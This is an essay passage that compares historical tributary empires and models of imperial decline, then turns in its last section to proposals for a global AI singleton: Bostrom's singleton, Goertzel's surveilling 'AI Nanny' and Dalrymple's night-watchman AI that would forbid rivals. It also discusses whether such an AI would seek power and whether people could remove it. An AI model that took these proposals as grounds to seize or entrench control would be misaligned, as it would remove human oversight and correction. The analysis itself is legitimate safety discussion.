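The Xiongnu were nomads who united the steppe north of China under Modu, their chanyu (supreme ruler) from 209 BC. In 200 BC they surrounded Gaozu, the first emperor of the Han dynasty, for seven days. A treaty in 198 BC gave the chanyu a Han bride and yearly deliveries of silk, wine and grain, and the two rulers addressed each other as brothers. Hui calls the relationship one of equals, but only the Han had to send goods. The two sides made a new treaty under nearly every new emperor or chanyu, often with larger gifts.

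Zhonghang Yue, a Han eunuch who went over to the Xiongnu, told Han envoys to stop arguing and make sure the silk and grain were of full measure and good quality. Otherwise, he said, Xiongnu horsemen would trample the crops at harvest. The Xiongnu still raided between treaties.

The early treaties fixed the quantities of goods, but no record of those quantities survives. The first figures come from 89 BC, when the chanyu demanded roughly 200,000 litres of wine, 100,000 litres of millet and 10,000 bolts of silk a year. The millet would have fed only a few hundred people. Goods on this scale could not support a nomad population, but they gave the chanyu luxuries to hand out to the chiefs under him.

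The Han refused. Emperor Wu had ended the treaties in 133 BC and gone to war, and by Hui's figures his armies killed or captured 489,500 Xiongnu over the next four decades. The war nearly bankrupted his government. The Xiongnu broke up only later, when rivals fought over the succession in the 50s BC. One of them, Huhanye, accepted Han suzerainty, sent a son as a hostage and came to court in 51 BC. He went home with 8,000 bolts of silk, about 1.5 tonnes of silk floss, gold, coins and 77 suits of clothes. A later chanyu who visited in 1 BC received 30,000 bolts and about 7.5 tonnes of floss. A chanyu who submitted could therefore get more silk from one visit than an independent one had demanded for a year.

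The Xiongnu also took revenue from the oasis states of the Tarim Basin, small farming and trading kingdoms along the desert's edge in what is now southern Xinjiang. Loulan, one of the better known, had about 14,000 people. The Xiongnu left the local kings in place and posted an official called the "Commandant of Slaves" near Karashahr, in the north of the basin, to levy taxes and labour. An envoy with the chanyu's token could travel from state to state and eat for free, while Han envoys had to pay for their food with silk.

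When the Han began competing for the Tarim Basin, Loulan's king sent one son as a hostage to the Xiongnu and another to the Han. Emperor Wu's officers captured the king and demanded an explanation. He answered that a small state between two large ones could have no peace unless it served both, and the emperor let him go home. The Han eventually had one of his successors assassinated. In 60 BC the Xiongnu king responsible for the region defected, and a Han protectorate replaced the Xiongnu office of Commandant of Slaves.

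### The Song and the Liao

In 1004 the Liao, a Khitan empire that stretched from Manchuria across the steppe, invaded Song China and reached Chanyuan, near the capital, Kaifeng. The Song had twice tried and failed to recover the strip of Chinese farmland that the Liao held around modern Beijing. Neither army now expected an easy victory.

The Song emperor privately told his envoy, Cao Liyong, that he would pay up to a million a year in silver and silk. The chief minister, Kou Zhun, threatened to behead Cao if he agreed to more than 300,000. According to a Song chronicle, when Cao returned, he held up three fingers to a servant, who told the emperor it was three million. The emperor cried out that this was too much, then added that it would be acceptable if it settled the matter.

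Under the treaty of January 1005, the Song paid 100,000 taels of silver and 200,000 bolts of silk a year. The two emperors recognised each other as Sons of Heaven and called each other brothers. Both sides agreed to return fugitives and to build no new fortifications or canals along the border, though they could repair old ones. Unlike Korea's ban of 1637, this ban on building applied to both parties.

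The Song partly got round it by flooding low ground to make a chain of ponds that cavalry could not easily cross. In 1042, when the Song was losing a war with Xi Xia, a Tangut state in the north-west, the Liao complained about the ponds and demanded territory. The Song offered more money instead. The peace lasted until the 1120s, when the Song helped Jurchen rebels destroy the Liao. The Jurchen founded the Jin dynasty and took northern China from the Song within a few years.

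| Date | Payment | Silver or silk | Status of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 BC | Han to the Xiongnu, for one visit | 8,000 bolts of silk, besides floss and gold | Vassal |
| 1 BC | Han to the Xiongnu, for one visit | 30,000 bolts of silk, besides floss | Vassal |
| 1005 | Song to the Liao, yearly | 100,000 taels, 200,000 bolts | Equal |
| 1042 | Song to the Liao, yearly | 200,000 taels, 300,000 bolts | Equal |
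| 1044 | Song to Xi Xia, yearly | 72,000 taels, 153,000 bolts, besides tea | Vassal |
| 1142 | Song to the Jin, yearly | 250,000 taels, 250,000 bolts | Suzerain |

Who paid whom does not reliably show which state ranked higher. Xi Xia was a vassal but received a subsidy from the Song. Only the Song payment to the Jin in 1142 was tribute in the strict sense, because the Song emperor had by then accepted that he was the Jin's subject.

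The Song's payments to the Liao were not a great burden. Wang Dan, a later Song chief minister, said that they cost less than a hundredth of what war would. Much of the silver came back, because the Liao bought more at the border markets than it sold. The payments were humiliating mainly to officials who thought that barbarians should be paying them. Letting the Liao keep the land around Beijing probably did the Song more harm, because it left no mountains between the steppe and the Song capital.

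### Why raid a country and not rule it?

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield gave the best-known explanation of this pattern in *The Perilous Frontier* (1989). He argued that a steppe ruler had little to tax at home, because herds moved and their owners could leave a chief they disliked. To hold many tribes together, the ruler needed goods to give their leaders, and China was the richest source. He therefore raided violently enough to frighten the Chinese court, offered peace in exchange for gifts and access to markets, and raided again when he wanted better terms.

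Such a ruler had good reason not to occupy Chinese land. His horsemen would have had to garrison towns, where Chinese armies could find them, and he would have needed officials to collect revenue that the Chinese government was already collecting for him. Barfield concluded that steppe empires depended on a strong China and tended to rise and fall with it. The Uighurs, who dominated Mongolia from 744 to 840, fit this pattern well. Like the hegemon in Kirk's model, they did better by preserving the state that paid them. When a rebellion nearly destroyed the Tang dynasty in the 750s, they sent cavalry to help save it. The Tang then paid them 20,000 bolts of silk a year and bought large numbers of their horses at high prices.

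In Barfield's account, the foreign dynasties that governed Chinese land, such as the Liao, the Jin and the Qing, usually came from Manchuria, where people were used to managing both farmers and herders. They took territory after China's central government had collapsed, leaving no government to extort. He treated the Mongols as an exception. Genghis Khan at first took gold, silk and a princess from the Jin and withdrew in 1214, but he resumed the war when the Jin court moved south, out of his reach.

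The historian Nicola Di Cosmo disputes the starting point, arguing in *Ancient China and Its Enemies* (2002) that the Xiongnu state grew out of a crisis. In 215 BC a Qin army drove the Xiongnu from their pastures inside the great bend of the Yellow River. They responded by concentrating power in a war leader, and under Modu they defeated their main steppe rivals before receiving any treaty payments from the Han. Di Cosmo also disputes that the steppe economy consisted only of herding. Archaeologists have found farming villages and ironworking in Xiongnu territory, and the chanyu had revenue from the oases and other nomads as well as from China.

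Barfield and Di Cosmo also disagree about the raids. Barfield sees them as a deliberate way to make the Han give more in exchange for peace. Di Cosmo sees many of them as a sign that the chanyu could not control his own commanders. In 177 BC a senior Xiongnu king invaded Han territory. Modu wrote to the Han emperor that the king had acted without permission and had been sent to fight in the west as punishment. This explanation suited Modu, but the Han court could not disprove it. Padró i Miquel and Yared analysed the same problem, in which a ruler cannot tell whether a vassal tried to prevent an attack or allowed it. Here the chanyu was in the vassal's position.

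Di Cosmo agrees that steppe rulers needed outside wealth to support their followers and bodyguards, but thinks they got better at obtaining it. The Xiongnu relied on tribute, the Turks and Uighurs added long-distance trade, the Liao and Jin taxed Chinese farmers through a separate administration, and the Mongols and Manchus eventually taxed all of China. In this scheme, avoiding occupation was a stage in the development of steppe government rather than a permanent feature.

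The years after 133 BC provide a rough test of Barfield's thesis. If Chinese gifts held the Xiongnu together, their empire should have weakened soon after Emperor Wu stopped the gifts, but it survived more than seventy years of war without a treaty. Barfield can reply that the Xiongnu still raided and traded at the border throughout. The civil war came just after the Xiongnu lost the oases, which fits Di Cosmo's argument about other revenue, but the king who lost them had defected because of a quarrel over the succession. Barfield's thesis seems to explain how an established steppe ruler behaved towards China better than it explains how the first steppe empire formed or why it fell.

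It also fits the Ming's dealings with the Mongols. In 1448 Esen, the leader of the Oirat Mongols, sent a tribute mission that claimed more than 3,000 members. Chinese officials counted far fewer and gave the mission about a fifth of what it had asked for. The next year Esen invaded and captured the emperor at Tumu. He briefly besieged Beijing, failed to get a good ransom for the emperor and returned him the following year. A century later another Mongol leader, Altan Khan, asked repeatedly for permission to trade and raided when the Ming refused, reaching the suburbs of Beijing in 1550. In 1571 the Ming made him a vassal prince, opened markets on the border and paid subsidies to his chiefs, and his large raids on China stopped.

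## How long tributary hegemonies lasted and what ended them

A tributary arrangement can be called stable if the suzerain stays dominant, if the two sides stay at peace, or if the vassal survives as a state. It can be stable in one of these senses but not another. The Ming's settlement with Altan Khan, for example, brought peace but little control over the steppe.

| Case | How long the suzerain dominated | Peace between the two | The vassal's fate |
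|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China and Joseon | 258 years | No war after 1637 | Survived |
| Golden Horde and Rus' | About 240 years | Repeated punitive raids | Moscow absorbed most of the principalities |
| Aztec Empire and its tributaries | Up to 93 years | Frequent revolts and reconquests | Many local dynasties outlasted the empire |
| Rome and Carthage | 52 years | No war until the last one | Rome destroyed it |
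| Huns and Constantinople | Under 30 years | Two large invasions | Survived for another thousand years |

Judged only by its years of peace with Rome, Carthage would have seemed a very safe vassal until shortly before Rome destroyed it. The Horde's khans, by contrast, kept control partly by raiding. Joseon did well in all three respects, but only after two Qing invasions.

### The Huns

The Huns, horsemen who reached the lands north of the Black Sea in the 370s, dominated both the eastern half of the Roman Empire and the Goths, Gepids and other peoples beyond the Danube. The imperial government in Constantinople paid them gold, while the peoples beyond the Danube fought in the Huns' armies under their own kings.

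The Eastern Roman Empire at first paid the Huns 350 pounds of gold a year. In the mid-430s, Roman envoys met two new Hun kings, the brothers Attila and Bleda, outside Margus, a town on the Danube. The Romans agreed to double the payment to 700 pounds, keep markets open on the Danube and pay eight gold coins for every Roman prisoner who had escaped from the Huns. They also promised not to ally with any people at war with the Huns, which gave the Huns limited influence over Roman foreign policy. After further invasions in the 440s, Attila raised the payment to 2,100 pounds a year and demanded another 6,000 at once, according to the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon.

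Gibbon thought the empire should have found the payment easy, since the sum was barely as large as a private fortune. He blamed officials who intercepted taxes on their way to the treasury. These losses occurred within the paying state, and the Huns still received the full amount because they dealt only with the emperor. Modern estimates put 2,100 pounds of gold at a few per cent of the eastern empire's yearly revenue.

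The Huns wanted fugitives returned as much as they wanted gold. Before Attila's time, several peoples living near the Danube had gone over to the Romans, and King Rua of the Huns threatened war unless Constantinople returned them. The Romans eventually handed over a number of refugees, including two children of the Hun royal house, Mama and Atakam, whom the Huns impaled at a fortress in Thrace. A royal refugee could come back as a rival king with Roman support, and a people that left took its soldiers with it. Demanding the return of fugitives therefore helped the Huns control both their subjects and the Romans.

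The foreword to Gordon's *Age of Attila* suggests that Attila could several times have overrun either half of the Roman Empire but held back, probably because he wanted to preserve a rich source of tribute and distrusted the influence of city life. Barfield gives a similar explanation for why steppe rulers left China alone. Constantinople's walls probably also deterred Attila. In 450 a new emperor, Marcian, stopped paying tribute. Attila turned west instead of punishing him, and was defeated in Gaul in 451. His hold over Constantinople had therefore ended before he died in 453.

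The Huns' subject peoples broke away the following year. The only account comes from Jordanes, in *The Divided Goths*, part of a history he wrote about a century later. He writes that the Goths under the Huns always had a Gothic ruler, but that this ruler could not refuse to fight even other Goths if Attila ordered it. After Attila's burial, his many sons wanted to divide the subject peoples and their kings equally by lot, like a family estate. Ardaric, king of the Gepids, revolted against this treatment, and others joined him. They beat the Huns in Pannonia beside a river called the Nedao, which nobody has identified for certain. Jordanes writes that nearly 30,000 died on the Hun side, including Attila's eldest son, Ellac.

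Under Attila, each king had an office worth keeping, and one who rebelled alone would have faced all the others. Attila's sons threatened every king's position at once when they proposed to divide the peoples among themselves, which explains why so many kings revolted together.

Jordanes blames the empire's fall on the ambition of Attila's sons. *Collapse of the Hunnic Empire* (2018) argues instead that the crisis began when Attila murdered Bleda in 445 and continued when he died without settling the succession, and that any civil war between the sons came after the battle of Nedao. Jordanes's account fits this reading fairly well, since he says the sons quarrelled over shares but the battle he reports is against the rebels. *The Kingdom of the Gepids* stresses Ardaric's strength, calling him the only vassal with the means to challenge Ellac. Some historians doubt that the battle happened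 as Jordanes describes it, and his casualty figure cannot be trusted. It is much more certain that the Huns lost their subjects within a few years of Attila's death, because those peoples soon appear as separate powers with their own treaties.

Attila's death freed Constantinople from its most dangerous extortioner, but it still had to pay several smaller ones. The Gepids took over Dacia, north of the Danube, and asked the emperor for peace and a yearly gift. The Goths settled in Pannonia. Attila's sons attacked the Gothic king Valamir there, in Jordanes's words "as though they were seeking fugitive slaves", and lost. The Goths then received yearly payments too, and plundered the Balkans when the money came late.

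### The Aztec Empire

The Aztec Empire began with a revolt by vassals. In the early fifteenth century the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, an island city on the site of modern Mexico City, paid tribute to nearby Azcapotzalco. Azcapotzalco's ruler died in 1426, and one of his sons seized the throne from another. In 1428 Tenochtitlan and Texcoco led a coalition that overthrew Azcapotzalco. They formed an alliance with Tlacopan, a smaller partner, and over the next ninety years the three conquered much of central and southern Mexico.

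The anthropologist Ross Hassig described Aztec rule as hegemonic in *Aztec Warfare* (1988). He distinguished force, which an army uses up whenever it marches, from power, which is other people's belief that it will march. A state that governs directly has to commit force to garrisons. The Aztecs usually left defeated kings in office, posted few garrisons and relied on fear of reprisal if tribute stopped. This took few troops and let them expand quickly, but a visible defeat could weaken that fear and so do them far more harm than the loss of the battle.

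The Aztecs had no draught animals or carts, and Hassig estimates that a porter carried about 23 kilograms. With one porter for every two warriors and a little under a kilogram of maize a day for each man, an army carried enough food for eight days. It could march out for three days, fight briefly and march home. To go farther, it had to eat in tributary towns along the road, which were ordered to prepare food in advance. When one of these towns defected, the army could no longer march as far in that direction.

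The tribute lists survive in the *Matrícula de Tributos* and in the *Codex Mendoza*, a painted manuscript that Mexica artists made for the Spanish about twenty years after the conquest. The lists group several hundred towns into nearly forty provinces and show what each province owed. Provinces near the capital sent bins of maize and beans, while distant ones sent lighter and more valuable goods. Xoconochco, on the Pacific coast near Guatemala, owed cacao, feathers, amber and forty jaguar skins. A porter carrying maize from there and eating from his load would have finished it before he reached Tenochtitlan. Almost every province sent cloth, and the total was well over a hundred thousand pieces a year.

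Other scholars find more administration than Hassig's account suggests. In *Aztec Imperial Strategies* (1996), Frances Berdan and colleagues divided the provinces into those that made regular payments and "strategic" ones on the frontiers, which gave occasional gifts and fought the empire's enemies. Pedro Carrasco's *The Tenochca Empire of Ancient Mexico* (1999) documents a mixture of subject kings, stewards and estates, especially in the Valley of Mexico. After defeating neighbouring Tlatelolco in 1473, for example, Tenochtitlan replaced its kings with governors. Michael Smith went further in "The Aztecs Paid Taxes, Not Tribute" (2014), arguing that the payments were taxes because they were regular, recorded and overseen by imperial officials.

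These findings mostly qualify Hassig's account. Stewards called calpixque supervised the tribute, but in most provinces local rulers still collected the goods and governed the people who produced them. The empire ruled almost directly in parts of its centre but resembled a military alliance at its edges, much like the layers in Watson's description of empires.

Tlaxcala, a confederation east of the capital, never submitted. The Aztecs conquered the land around it, cut off its supplies of salt and cotton, and fought it in regular "flower wars". One of Cortés's soldiers later reported that Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, said he could have conquered Tlaxcala but left it independent to train his warriors and supply captives for sacrifice. That may have been an excuse. Hassig thinks the Aztecs were wearing Tlaxcala down to avoid the losses of a direct assault, but this left them with an angry and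 experienced enemy in the middle of their empire.

### How the tributaries changed sides

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Totonacs there had been paying tribute to the Aztecs for several decades and complained to him about it. He persuaded them to arrest five of Moctezuma's tribute collectors, then secretly freed two and sent them to Moctezuma with friendly messages. The Totonacs could now expect Aztec punishment, so they needed Cortés to stay.

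Tlaxcala fought Cortés for several weeks and then joined him. It had to choose again in the summer of 1520, when the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. Some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to kill the survivors, but the majority kept the alliance. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute and a share of whatever they conquered.

Cuitlahuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma, reportedly offered a year without tribute to towns that would fight the Spaniards. He died of smallpox within about three months, in an epidemic that killed a great many people on both sides. Meanwhile, Cortés attacked towns east of the capital one by one. A town that submitted got protection and often a ruler of its own choosing, and its men joined the next campaign.

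Texcoco's defection did the most damage, because Texcoco was a founder of the empire. Moctezuma had backed one candidate in a disputed succession there in 1515, and a rival prince, Ixtlilxochitl, resented it. Ixtlilxochitl brought soldiers and supplies to Cortés, who used Texcoco as a base for thirteen small warships on the lake. About 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies besieged Tenochtitlan from May 1521. At the end of June the Mexica won a battle, and their priests predicted complete victory within days. Most of the Spaniards' allies went home. They came back after the deadline passed without a Mexica victory, and Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August.

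Hassig gives Cortés's local allies most of the credit for the Aztec defeat. The Spaniards could break an Aztec battle line with guns, crossbows and horses, but were too few to exploit the gap. Tlaxcala had enough warriors to do so, but they had never been able to break the line reliably. Cortés also gave towns that distrusted one another a common leader, though many probably expected to be rid of him afterwards.

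Hegemonic rule probably made the Aztec collapse faster, since no garrisons held the tributaries, but more administration might not have prevented it. The Inca Empire had a large road system, governors and resettled populations, yet the Spaniards overthrew it a decade later, also helped by subject peoples and a disputed succession. Close ties did not guarantee loyalty either, as Texcoco sided with the Spaniards despite being among the cities most closely tied to Tenochtitlan.

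*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models why such revolts spread. Factions either pool their resources, which the system divides according to influence, or defect, which leaves them worse off at first but increases their influence later. While they cooperate, influence becomes concentrated at the top, and Lawson and Oak find that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. A weak faction may defect alone without much effect, but every defection makes the remaining factions worse off. Once enough of them are close to leaving, one more defection starts a cascade.

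The model was not fitted to data, so it shows only that collapse can come suddenly without a large outside shock. It also leaves out the soldiers that vassals supplied, which made defections more dangerous for the Huns and Aztecs. Suppose a suzerain has 20,000 soldiers of its own and ten vassals with 5,000 each. A vassal that changes sides takes 5,000 soldiers from one army and adds them to the other, so the two sides are equal once seven vassals have defected. If an outside ally brings the rebels the equivalent of 15,000 soldiers, six vassals are enough to outnumber the suzerain. If quarrelling heirs also keep half of the suzerain's own soldiers at home, five are enough.

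### What data on imperial lifespans show

Individual collapses cannot show how long such arrangements usually lasted. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used a list of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled. Their average duration was about 220 years, and the lifespans fitted an exponential distribution:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/220)

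Here T is an empire's lifespan and P is the chance that it lasts at least t years. With this distribution the risk of collapse does not depend on age, so an empire has about a 37 per cent chance of ending in the next century whether it is 20 years old or 400.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and an exponential curve again fitted their lifespans well. His test is somewhat lenient because he took the curve's average from the same data he tested it against. He also counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately.

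Neither study separates tributary empires from directly ruled ones. Ciliberti mentions client states and indirect rule but deliberately groups all of them together. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reproduces the original list, which allows a rough comparison. Seven of the list's entries are steppe powers that took much of their income from settled neighbours: the Xiongnu, the Rouran, two Turkic empires, the Huns, the White Huns and the Avars. They lasted 96 years on average, compared with 240 for the other 34.

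This is weak evidence that tributary rule was short-lived. Steppe powers differed from the rest in much more than how they collected revenue, and Parthia, which ruled through many vassal kings, is listed as lasting 700 years. The dates also cover each empire as a whole, not its hold over any one vassal. For example, the list starts Rome at about AD 1, a century and a half after Carthage was destroyed.

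### A model of rise and decline

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, tried to explain decline as well as measure it. They modelled an empire's territory, x, with the equation

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

where t is the number of years from the peak, negative beforehand. Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero and territory grows at a rate r. The term reaches 1 at the peak, which stops growth, and then keeps rising, so the empire shrinks faster and faster. Roman and colleagues call this growing burden the "chronophage", or time-eater, and interpret it as the cost of administration and coordination. α is the rate at which it grows. For Britain, the fitted curve leaves a little over half of the peak territory in 1948 and less than 1 per cent in 1973.

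They fitted the equation to fourteen empires: four maritime, six on land and four wartime ones such as Nazi Germany. The table shows some of them. The last column shows the typical gap between the curve and the data, as a share of the empire's largest size.

| Empire | Fitted peak | Early growth, r, per year | Growth of the burden, α, per year | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1923 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 4% |
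| Portuguese | 1823 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Qing and Republic of China | 1824 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Mongol | 1292 | 10.4% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Islamic Caliphate | 747 | 36.7% | 0.05% | 7% |
| Imperial Japan | 1944 | 13.4% | 800% | 6% |

Britain provides the best support for interpreting the fitted values as growth rates of the administrative burden. Its overseas colonial service grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year between 1900 and 1954, close to the fitted 7.1 per cent. Qing government spending grew by about 2 per cent a year, also near the fitted value. But the fitted value for Japan is 800 per cent, which would mean that the burden multiplied almost 3,000 times in one year. No administration grows that fast, so the value just reflects Japan's defeat in 1945.

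The fits also depend on how Roman and colleagues prepared the data. They filled in points between the recorded sizes and measured the error against those points. They smoothed out sudden drops that they judged implausible, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. That drop was mostly Brazil, which did become independent in 1822. For China, they continued the series after 1949 with Taiwan alone, which makes a change of government on the mainland look as if China lost nearly all its territory.

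The model excludes eight other empires (the Roman, Byzantine, Ottoman, Holy Roman, Ming, Safavid, Dutch and Danish) because each failed to meet at least one of four conditions: a consistent set of institutions, sustained expansion, local dominance during the rise, and early growth that seemed to require few resources. It is reasonable to limit a model to cases it suits, but Rome was excluded partly because of its long plateau before decline, which would count against the model's curve. Ciliberti's larger sample is also inconsistent with the curve. On his measure, empires that lasted under three centuries, such as those of the Huns and Aztecs, stayed near their largest size until they collapsed.

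Roman and colleagues classify empires by geography and war, and in their equation land under governors counts the same as land under vassal kings. If administration weakens empires over time, a suzerain that avoids it should last longer. Nobody has tested this, and the rough comparison of steppe powers with other powers suggests the opposite.

### Who is missing from the lists

Short-lived states are less likely to get into any dataset, which can distort both the average lifespan and the pattern of risk. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*), which contradicts Arbesman's constant risk. Wand (*A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, 2024) showed that missing states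 could produce the same pattern. One of the two databases Scheffer's team used mostly sampled history once a century, so it could easily miss a state that lasted from 1210 to 1280.

Wand assumed that a state's real risk of ending does not change with age, and that a state lasting t years enters the data with probability 1 − e^(−λt), where a larger λ means that researchers find short-lived states more easily. If λ is 1/50, a state that lasted 20 years has a 33 per cent chance of inclusion and one that lasted 200 years has a 98 per cent chance. If states really last 150 years on average, the recorded average is then about 188 years, and the most common recorded lifespan is about 70 years, although the shortest lifespans are really the most common. Young states look safe because many that died young are missing from the data. Wand's model fitted one database about as well as Scheffer's did and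 the other slightly less well, so it is not yet clear which is right.

Tributary hegemonies probably suffer more from this problem than states do. If a king pays for ten years and then stops, historians may record a war and an indemnity rather than a hegemony. Loose overlordship also lacks clear dates. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes a collection of more than 440 states that excluded 30 others because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Those excluded include Srivijaya, Tonga's maritime empire and the Yap Empire in the western Pacific, all of which historians often describe as networks of tribute. Kemp also warns that an "end" in the data may be anything from complete collapse to a coup, and that the causes still need coding.

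### What ended them

The sixteen cases below have the same bias, because they are the ones with good records. Assigning a main cause to each also takes judgement. Defeat by another great power ended five of them, including the two longest, China's suzerainty over Vietnam and the Ottomans' over Wallachia and Moldavia. Succession disputes were the main cause only twice but contributed to four other endings. Coordinated revolts ended three hegemonies, and in all three a disputed succession had helped divide the dominant side. In these cases, no vassal that outgrew the rest brought down its suzerain without help.

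The usual causes do not explain how the Yuan, Oyo and Britain lost their vassals. They lost them mainly because of trouble at home or a decision to withdraw, and the vassals needed to do very little.

| Case | Approximate dates | Main cause of ending | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria and Israel | 738–720 BC | Conversion to direct rule | Outside ally (Egypt) |
| Athens and its allies | 478–404 BC | Defeat by another great power (Sparta) | Coordinated revolt, outside ally (Persia) |
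| Rome and Carthage | 201–149 BC | Destruction of the vassal | None |
| Rome and its client kings | 189 BC–AD 106 | Conversion to direct rule | Succession disputes in the kingdoms |
| Xiongnu and the Tarim oases | 176–60 BC | Succession dispute | Pressure from another great power (Han China) |
| Huns and their subject peoples | AD 375–454 | Coordinated revolt | Succession dispute, a vassal that outgrew the rest (the Gepids) |
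| Golden Horde and Rus' | 1240–1480 | Succession disputes | A vassal that outgrew the rest (Moscow), defeat by another great power (Timur) |
| Yuan China and Goryeo | 1259–1356 | Rebellion in China | None |
| Azcapotzalco and its tributaries | 1370–1428 | Coordinated revolt | Succession dispute, a vassal that outgrew the rest (Tenochtitlan) |
| Aztec Empire and its tributaries | 1428–1521 | Coordinated revolt with an outside ally (Spain) | Succession dispute in Texcoco |
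| China and Vietnam | 1428–1885 | Defeat by another great power (France) | None |
| Ottomans, Wallachia and Moldavia | 15th century–1878 | Defeat by another great power (Russia) | Outside ally (Russia) |
| Qing China and Joseon | 1637–1895 | Defeat by another great power (Japan) | None |
| Oyo and Dahomey | 1748–1823 | Revolt inside Oyo | None |
| Britain and the Indian princely states | 1800–1947 | British withdrawal | Conversion to direct rule by India and Pakistan |
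| Napoleonic France and Prussia | 1807–1813 | Defeat by another great power (Russia) | Outside allies (Russia and Britain) |

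## Proposals for an AI that forbids rivals but does not govern

Rival powers, succession disputes and rebellious vassals ended most of these hegemonies. A singleton in Bostrom's sense has no rivals by definition, and an AI need not have a successor. Several writers have proposed building an AI that would keep the peace and stop anyone from creating a competitor, while people continued to govern themselves. The proposals differ in how much else the AI would do and how people could remove it.

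### How much control a singleton needs

Bostrom (1998) explained in an email that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with the world acting efficiently as a whole. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else would count under the definition in his later paper. Any of these could solve problems that require the whole world to coordinate. Bostrom lists four: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality if one group gets a decisive technology first, and evolution towards a future nobody would want.

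A bare veto would help with some of these problems more than others. An AI could use it to end an arms race by forbidding the arms, or a space race by forbidding the launches. It could also keep any group from gaining a decisive technology, though not from getting very rich in ordinary ways. Evolution is much harder to veto. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could change which traits help individuals survive and multiply, but an AI that did that would be governing.

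Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligent singleton would behave like a large bureaucracy and try to expand its powers. He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. Competitors may overtake or invade a badly run country, its people can leave, and reformers can copy a better neighbour. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply, and Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make a bad one permanent. A veto-only AI would preserve some of these checks, because separate countries would still compete under it, but nothing outside the AI could correct it.

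### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine to delay the Singularity, the point at which vastly superhuman AI would transform the world in ways nobody can predict. He argued that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, that nobody can halt its development, and that governments are too slow to monitor it. He also thought a mildly superhuman AI would be much easier to build than one that could safely become vastly superhuman.

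The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. Its goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its mission and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

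But Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. An AI with those duties and the robots to carry them out would run much of the economy.

Some people feared that absolute power would corrupt the Nanny. Goertzel replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. Another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to AIs competing with equals, and the Nanny would have none. But an AI without competitors can still find more resources useful for pursuing its goals. Goertzel conceded that if someone found a fatal flaw in the plan just after the Nanny took over, people would be unable to undo it.

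*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, cites an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a safe Nanny means solving most of the problems of building a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts on human values. Goertzel thought the Nanny was easier because it would barely modify itself, so its engineers would not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesign. That removes one hard problem, but the Nanny would still have to understand correctly, from the start, what counts as a dangerous technology and what most people would oppose.

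In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. Nobody could then build anything more intelligent than a machine designed in the first decades of AI.

### A watchman that guards boundaries

In August 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed a "night watchman Singleton" that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep those AIs from going to war. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his statements.

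Dalrymple described what it should maximise, which in symbols is

U = minᵢ min(Bᵢ, Rᵢ)

Bᵢ measures how badly anyone has violated the boundaries of citizen i, and Rᵢ measures how far that citizen falls short of a basic share of natural resources. Each is zero when there is no violation or shortfall and negative otherwise. Suppose one citizen scores −5 because of an assault, another scores −2 for lack of water, and everyone else scores zero. U is the lowest score, −5, so the watchman cannot make up for the assault by enriching a million other people. Once every citizen reaches zero, the watchman gains nothing by doing more.

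If one person is stuck at −5 whatever the watchman does, the formula gives it no reason to bring water to the person at −2, or to stop a thousand others from falling to −4. Dalrymple gave the formula in a tweet, so it is only a sketch. The basic share of resources also requires more than a veto, since someone has to supply it.

A boundary here is whatever separates a person from their surroundings. Dalrymple hoped to define it mathematically with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside and outside of a system, so anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Violence and pandemics cross the boundary from outside, but cancer grows within it, so this watchman would leave cancer alone, while Goertzel's Nanny would try to cure it.

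Dalrymple was betting that people can specify conditions for safety without first specifying everything they value. *Safety First* gives his example: you don't need to understand music to know that sound below 80 decibels will not damage your ears. But it also reports that he was optimistic about finding conditions that would hold for a few weeks, until someone had a better solution, and that relying on them for decades could be risky. A permanent watchman would have to do that. Dalrymple also accepted that a single failure of the watchman would be fatal.

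### A watchman for the great powers

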